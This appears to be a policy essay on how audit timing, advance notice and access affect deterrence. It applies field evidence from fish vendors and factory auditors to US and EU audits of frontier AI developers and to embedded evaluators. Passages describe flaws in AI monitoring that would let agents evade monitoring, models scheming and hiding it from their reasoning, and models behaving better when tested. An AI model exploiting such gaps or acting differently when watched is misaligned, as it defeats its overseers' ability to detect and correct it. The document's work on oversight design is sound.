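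Whatever hospitals did differently during inspections, they seem to have stopped when the inspectors left. Inspectors visit every 18 to 36 months, so an improvement confined to inspection weeks affects only one week in 78 to 156. In a response quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, the Joint Commission urged hospitals to treat every week like an inspection week. Hospitals presumably already knew that they should, so the advice seems to add little.

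Barnett and colleagues measured the effect of having an inspector in the building, not the deterrent effect of a possible visit. Every hospital also faced a possible visit in the comparison weeks, and standards might have been lower in all of them without that threat, so the study doesn't show that unannounced visits fail to deter. Measuring deterrence would require a comparison with hospitals that expected no visit, or an announced one.

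The Chilean trial doesn't show whether compliance lasts either, because selling hake was legal by the time the mystery shoppers returned six months later. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite longer-term evidence from an Indian scheme to penalise nurses who neglected their duties. It worked at first, but the health officials running it undermined it, and after 18 months it had no effect. The failure is a practical example of the commitment problem in inspection games.

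### When the firm pays the auditor

More frequent or better-timed audits achieve little if auditors won't report what they find. In Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to have a yearly audit by a private auditor they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment covering 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

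Under the existing system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported about 7% of factories as over the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% were, so the auditors caught roughly one violator in eight. In the running example, a detection probability that low would raise the deterrence threshold from 10% to about 42%.

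The researchers chose half of the factories at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. These factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

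The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is unclear from the experiment whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. The repeat measurements resemble the "vigilant incentives" that Bova and colleagues recommend. The result is still the best field evidence that an overseer can increase compliance by changing who chooses and pays the auditors, without adding audits.

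Random assignment may not be enough if the audited party can still reward the auditor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities whose air quality stations are run by outside firms. The cities didn't choose the firms, and the assignments were unrelated to any measured city characteristic. But cities could give their assigned firm other contracts, and air pollution dropped around the time they signed them. A reform affected these contracts where officials were still eligible for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older. This pattern is suspicious, although the contracts might also have paid for work that really cleaned the air. A regulator that assigns auditors to AI developers at random should also restrict the auditors' other business with those developers.

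### Why the results differ

Surprise inspections helped in both trials that tested them, in Chile and Rajasthan. More frequent inspection helped in Indonesia, did little in Gujarat and may have done harm in Chile. Differences in how quickly people could hide a violation and what happened if an inspector found it seem to explain much of the disagreement.

| Case | How quickly people could hide the violation | What they faced if caught | What seems to have worked |
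|---|---|---|---|
| Hake vendors | Minutes | A $200 fine, with leniency for "frozen" fish | Unpredictable visits |
| Village roads | Hardly possible after construction | Public exposure, seldom prosecution | A certain audit, announced in advance |
| Gujarat factories | Probably hours, by running their filters | Severe penalties mainly for extreme polluters | Independent auditors and targeted visits |
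| Volkswagen | Seconds, automatically | Billions of dollars | A test under unfamiliar conditions |

A vendor can move fish into a cooler as inspectors walk in, so they need to catch him unprepared. The inspection date matters less for a road, because its thickness is a permanent record of what the builders did. This fits the theory of look-back. The date matters a lot for air, because yesterday's pollution has largely blown away by the time a monitor switches on.

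Repeated visits can help an overseer find more violations, but they also show the people being inspected how the overseer searches. Vendors in Chile, for example, learned that inspectors were lenient about frozen fish. Inspectors who dig up a road also reveal their method, but a village that knows the method still has to buy the gravel to pass. An overseer that audits often should therefore vary its methods and close loopholes like the frozen-fish excuse as soon as it finds them.

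Extra inspections did so little in Gujarat because factories slightly over the limit had little reason to fear a penalty, so doubling the visits only doubled a small risk. The Chilean fine was modest in dollars but large for the vendors, and inspectors could impose it on the spot. Frontier developers, too, have to face penalties for ordinary violations as well as scandals.

### From fish stalls to frontier developers

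The finding that people exploit predictable inspections should also apply to frontier AI developers, because it holds for vendors, drivers and city governments. If fish sellers could adapt within a month, a company with lawyers, data analysts and a government affairs office can surely adapt too. It may also learn from its rivals' audits. In Chile, about 4% of vendors in uninspected markets near inspected ones began hiding or icing hake, presumably because they had heard about the inspections. Frontier developers hire each other's staff and may use the same few auditors, so news of an audit method could spread just as easily.

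Frequent inspections can teach the inspected party how inspectors work. This danger is probably smaller for AI, because audits of any one developer may be years apart and the auditors' tests will have changed a lot in between. But a developer can learn more from one long audit than a vendor can from a two-minute inspection of a stall, especially if the developer's employees help run the tests.

Overseers could cheaply copy the mystery shoppers by buying access to a public model through ordinary customer accounts, giving it new tasks, and comparing the results with those from the version the developer submitted for testing. This would expose a developer that tested one version and sold another. It wouldn't cover models the developer uses only internally or show how many test runs the developer had discarded, so it could supplement an audit but not replace one.

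Effect sizes from other industries, such as the 19-point fall in hake sales, don't indicate how much less a developer would game its benchmarks, because the gains, the penalties and the chance of discovery all differ. Large companies can also challenge a finding in court or lobby to change the rules, which a vendor facing a $200 fine is unlikely to attempt. Volkswagen is closer to a frontier developer in size and expertise, but it is a single case, and it is known because the cheating was discovered.

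Testing audit timing on the developers themselves would also be slow. Suppose that unpredictable audits cut the share of quarters with gaming from 50% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, a trial would need about 90 developer-quarters under each schedule. Five developers provide 20 developer-quarters a year, so the trial would take about nine years, even if every quarter were independent and the researchers could always find out whether gaming had occurred. An overseer that wants to deter gaming before then will have to use indirect evidence to choose its audit schedule.

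## Notice, timing and access in frontier AI audits today

Illinois was the first American state to require frontier developers to have independent audits, and it lets the developer choose the date of each audit. Other laws rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. Voluntary programmes go further in some ways, but only as far as each developer agrees.

### An annual audit in Illinois

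Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audit requirement begins in January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the one that left the state Senate), applies the requirement to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The yearly audit covers compliance with the act's rules on managing catastrophic risk.

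The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules are stricter than those for the factory audits in Gujarat, but they don't include the random assignment or central payment that researchers tested there. They also don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report.

Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The developer may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The audit rules don't require it to keep the test logs a later auditor would depend on, so how far back an auditor can look will depend largely on what the developer has chosen to store.

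The audit could expose some kinds of gaming. The same part of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could ask whether a developer used a deliberately weak harness to get a reassuringly low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. The developer would have a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. An inflated programming score would normally fall outside the audit, since it is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

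Fines under the act are small for companies of this size. The law firm briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. In the running example, a quarter's gaming earns $10 million and an audit covering the whole year finds it half the time, so the developer would have to lose at least $20 million on discovery for gaming not to pay. With a $1 million fine, the other $19 million would have to come from lost sales, reputational damage and other legal claims. If auditors caught only one violation in eight, as in Gujarat, the total would have to be at least $80 million.

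Publication therefore matters more than the fine. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and the auditor's report. It can first redact trade secrets and material that might harm security, but it must describe and justify each redaction where possible. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials may struggle to tell whether a developer has removed a trade secret or something that was only embarrassing.

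### Reports without audits in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but the law firm Cooley (2026) points out that neither requires an independent audit. Both states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. New York raises the cap to $3 million for repeat violations, but California does not raise it.

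Under SB 53, developers also assess the risks of using their own models internally and normally send the state summaries every three months, but they write these summaries themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It concludes that California still has to strengthen the outside evaluation system these checks depend on.

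Other proposals would create licensed private inspectors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire. DLA Piper adds that Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. Under the Illinois act, a developer could comply with a designated federal law instead if that law required equivalent audits, so a weak federal scheme wouldn't automatically replace the state's.

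A state can also investigate after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public as well as endangering it. A state can use a subpoena to get records from long before anyone suspected a problem, so it can examine some past conduct without a surprise visit. But the records have to exist, and a prosecutor needs a reason to ask for them.

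California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, a developer would owe $20 million after 8,000 proven violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be much more. No court has ruled on the claims, which concern unsafe testing and misleading statements about safety, not benchmark scores.

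### Larger fines in Europe

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these aren't enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

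For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the penalty in the running example were 600 instead of 200, the deterrence threshold would fall from 10% to about 3%, even if the developer lost no customers. The Commission must set fines in proportion to the violation, so few developers would expect the maximum. The Act also sets no audit rate, which makes it hard for a developer to judge how likely an evaluation is.

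When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. The developer therefore learns what the evaluators are looking for before they start.

Some developers have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. The developer arranges this testing as part of its own risk assessment, so it knows in advance when it will happen.

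### Voluntary tests and a promise at the White House

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements. The developer knows roughly when tests will happen because it plans the release, and it faces no fine for refusing them. CAISI can still influence a developer that wants government contracts or fears regulation. CAISI's staff also don't depend on the developer for their salaries.

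In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR, they agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. They could meet the second commitment with anything from a short annual review to a permanent on-site team. ITPro reports that OpenAI has presented its agreements with four outside assessors as part of its commitments under the accord.

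None of these American arrangements appears to give an overseer the right to arrive unannounced. The Illinois audit rules don't mention unannounced visits, and California and New York have no compulsory audit that could include one. CAISI and the outside assessors need the developer's consent.

European law comes closest to such a right. EU product-safety rules let market authorities carry out unannounced inspections, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave the Commission's AI Office the same powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. Those systems could include a chatbot, but the power concerns the product's compliance and doesn't establish a programme of surprise audits of frontier models. The separate procedure for evaluating the model itself begins with a request.

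### What gives an audit away

Unannounced inspections are common in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) consider how such inspections might work for AI. They expect the inspections to give evaluators a better view of ordinary conditions, but doubt that developers would readily agree to them.

A first audit is almost impossible to keep secret because the two sides have to negotiate a contract covering what the auditors can see, what they can publish and what happens if a court demands their notes. OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-like access for outside evaluators on 12 September 2026, and the company announced agreements with four organisations 65 days later, which is ample time to clean up test logs.

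Security checks also give the developer advance notice of an audit. The developer may have to vet each auditor, prepare a laptop that stays in the building, open accounts on its internal systems and find employees to supervise the visit. If the auditors request access to the training logs, the developer also learns which records they intend to read. Charnock and colleagues add that a surprise visit could be expensive if the company had to free up staff at short notice or pause a large training run.

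A developer can predict when an audit will happen, because it sets its own release dates and, in Illinois, arranges its own annual audit. It may also be able to guess the timing from the auditors' other commitments, since few organisations can do this work.

An overseer could deal with most of these warnings in advance. It could sign a contract that covers several years and have the developer vet a pool of perhaps 20 auditors and set up inactive accounts for them. A lottery would then choose the date, and three auditors from the pool would arrive that morning. The developer would still have the time between their arrival and their first look at the records. Even an hour or two is long enough to delete a log, so the overseer would still need copies of the logs stored outside the company.

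Surprise visits can also leave auditors unprepared. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a team on a short surprise visit would probably have missed it.

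If auditors' unfamiliarity with the systems cut detection to 20%, it would do as much harm as three weeks' notice did in the running example. The overseer therefore needs auditors who already know the company and ask questions it can't predict.

### Ad hoc, periodic and event-based reviews

The easiest review to arrange is a single one that both sides agree would be useful, such as METR's three weeks at Anthropic. Such ad hoc reviews are a sensible way to try a new method, but they do little to deter gaming. A developer could game a score in one quarter out of ten, invite auditors only in the other nine, and receive a series of clean reports. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about developers commissioning reviews when they expect good results.

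Periodic reviews stop the developer from deciding when it is reviewed. They also let evaluators repeat the same tests and see whether the company has fixed earlier problems. But the developer can use the time between reviews to prepare, by choosing which documents to show or telling staff what to say. Three months between reviews is also a long time for a company that may change its models, tools and monitoring several times in that period.

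Event-based reviews follow a change that makes an earlier assessment unreliable, such as a jump in ability, new tools for a model, or the failure of a safeguard. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, has suggested testing when a model beats the previous best on general capability benchmarks or when a developer makes a major change to a released system. Evaluators are scarce, and this approach uses them when they are likely to learn most.

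A review triggered by an event often depends on the developer to report that event. Its staff may be the only people who know that an unreleased model has improved or that a monitor has failed, and they may disagree with the evaluators about whether the change is large enough to require a review. Some events, such as accidents, trigger a review only after harm has occurred.

Using a benchmark score to trigger reviews could encourage gaming. If a review starts when an internal model scores above 80%, a developer may prefer to test it with a harness that gives 78%. Developers normally want high scores to impress customers, but this matters little for a model they don't sell. An overseer could reduce the temptation by adding a few random reviews, whatever score the developer reports.

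Charnock and colleagues propose combining periodic and event-based reviews for now, and replacing them with continuous assessment where possible. They see less need for surprise when the evidence is hard to manipulate, which agrees with the theory of look-back. It would be unwise to assume that a developer's own test logs are hard to manipulate.

### Why the final version is too late

Most outside testing has been done shortly before release, on the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, and the danger can depend as much on the model's permissions and who monitors it as on the model itself.

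Training can also remove visible evidence of problems. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo suggesting that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, may increase during training and then disappear from its written reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the final version could conclude that the scheming had never occurred, but would be more likely to notice it with access to earlier checkpoints and training records.

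Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it sells evaluations and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the piece. The Hugging Face attack still supports the argument, because the agents were running in an internal test. Early access also helps auditors check for benchmark gaming, since the training data and the number of discarded test runs are easier to examine before a developer has chosen its final model and published a score.

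A model can recognise a test and behave more safely during it even when the developer had no warning of the test. Apollo Research (2026) calls this problem evaluation awareness.

### Evaluators who stay

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access to its systems, documents and staff, so they don't depend on surprise visits. They also don't need a new contract for each investigation, and they can build up knowledge that a visiting team lacks.

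Other industries have long had embedded inspectors. Each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. The main federal bank regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and a slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present. These inspectors work for the government, whereas the first embedded AI evaluators are private organisations that developers have invited.

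The main benefit of embedded evaluators, for an overseer worried about gaming, would be that they could choose what to check at short notice. Suppose a developer has published 40 safety evaluations and gamed one of them. Each week, resident evaluators pick one at random and compare it with the original logs. If they pick the gamed evaluation, they have a 50% chance of exposing the gaming. Their chance of exposing it within a year is 1 − (1 − 0.5/40)⁵², or about 48%. In the running example, a 5% chance is enough to deter gaming, so five random checks a year would be enough. This assumes that the logs are complete and that repeat checks of the same evaluation are independent.

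The developer should have little influence over the evaluators' choices. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and making the developer explain every refusal. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with limited redactions. Unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board, and eventually to a government body if the board didn't act.

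CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers used OpenAI's devices and were accompanied by OpenAI staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

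Other overseers could copy the pilot's use of a cut-off date. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system during the visit, but the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before the first day. With such a cut-off, a developer gains nothing from last-minute improvements, provided it keeps the older version and its records.

### The limits that developers set

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 allow longer visits. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, with access to training data, intermediate checkpoints and the results of training runs. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

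Agreeing on an audit's scope gives the developer advance notice of what will be inspected, even if the evaluators are always on site. METR's first assessment, for example, will cover OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI knows that the assessment doesn't cover the others. If a developer has five comparable runs and evaluators may inspect only one, named in advance, the audit rate for the other four is zero. Choosing the run at random after the work had finished would make any of the five subject to a possible audit, with the same amount of inspection.

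The interview rules also give OpenAI advance notice. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. That might well deter an employee who wanted to report a gamed score. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

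Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a useful safeguard. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it breaks the promise of employee-level access. On the published terms he seems to be right, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

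### Scarce evaluators and their independence

Permanent teams would use a large share of the available specialists. METR has placed six people at Anthropic. Doing the same at five developers would take 30 people, which could be all of METR's staff as of January 2026, or about a tenth of a profession of 300. Those people would have less time for research and pre-release testing. Each developer also has to provide supervision, computing power and a coordinator for the visit, though much of this resembles the work of taking on a new employee.

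Placing two evaluators at each company would take only 10 people, but each pair could hardly cover everything from biology to network security. It may be better to keep a small resident team and bring in specialists when the team finds something it can't judge. Sharing contracts and security checks would also reduce setup costs.

Evaluators who spend years in a developer's office may become reluctant to criticise the people around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators' colleagues outside the developer review the findings from time to time. They also mention waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor. In American banking, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. To prevent gaming of audits, a ban on joining the audited developer seems more important than one on joining a competitor, because an auditor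 who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient.

The field is small enough that moves to AI developers are common. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. There is no reason to think either was lenient because of this. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that it is unfair to criticize people for such ties when expertise is rare, and that a better objection is that evaluators fear losing access if they speak out. That concern applies to any evaluator who needs a developer's permission to do their work.

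Commercial ties can also make it unclear whom an assessor serves. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may be very useful to OpenAI and still not be a suitable auditor for anyone else.

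The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has set out minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. This is better than leaving each evaluator to negotiate alone, which would let a developer choose whichever one asked for least. But the forum's members compete for access, so a shared standard will help only if they refuse work that doesn't meet it. A regulator could set the conditions itself, so that evaluators wouldn't have to decide whether to refuse.

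### From access to evidence

Another problem, summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), is that an evaluator may spend months in a developer's office and still be unable to support a conclusion about the developer's scores.

During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended the investigators' visit from the planned two days to six. The investigators could read transcripts and ask questions, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, so they couldn't be sure they had seen everything important.

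The public can have even less information than the evaluators. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the evaluators hadn't verified this.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting with a specific safety claim that evaluators can verify or falsify. For example, a developer might claim that it ran a danger test three times with the harness it disclosed and published all three results. To check for gaming, evaluators could compare this claim with the logs and the records of computing use. They could then report which records they asked for, which they received and whether the claim was true. An overseer would learn much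 more from that report than from a statement that the evaluators had "deep access".

To deter gaming, an audit must also be able to produce findings that hurt the developer. Charnock and colleagues mention that contracts could let a developer withdraw before publication, which would make developers more willing to take part. That might be reasonable for a first pilot, but it would ruin an audit meant as a deterrent. A developer with a bad result could withdraw, and the only harm to it would be whatever trust it lost by withdrawing. If such a clause is necessary, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that the developer has used it.

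### The arrangements compared

Nobody has measured the detection probability for any of these arrangements, so the table lists what auditors can see instead. The penalty includes damage to reputation wherever findings become public.

| Arrangement | Audit rate | Basis for detection | Penalty | Advance signal | Look-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Once a year | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Developer hires the auditor and arranges the date | Depends on the records kept |
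| California SB 53 | No compulsory audit | Developer's reports; investigations | Up to $1 million per violation | Reporting dates are known | Through investigations, if records exist |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No compulsory audit | Developer's reports; investigations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Reporting dates are known | Through investigations, if records exist |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No fixed rate | Documents, model access, possibly source code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Formal request with reasons and a deadline | Through documents; otherwise unknown |
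| CAISI testing | Before some releases; rate unknown | Unreleased models; other access unknown | No fine for refusing | Developer's release plans | Unknown |
| White House accord | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary; mainly reputation | Unknown | Unknown |
| METR team at Anthropic | Continuous | Much the same access as Anthropic's risk staff | Mainly reputation | No arrival to prepare for; other signals unknown | Unknown |
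| Apollo team at OpenAI | One four-month pilot | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Mainly reputation | Claims, models and periods agreed beforehand | Earlier checkpoints and training records within the agreed scope |
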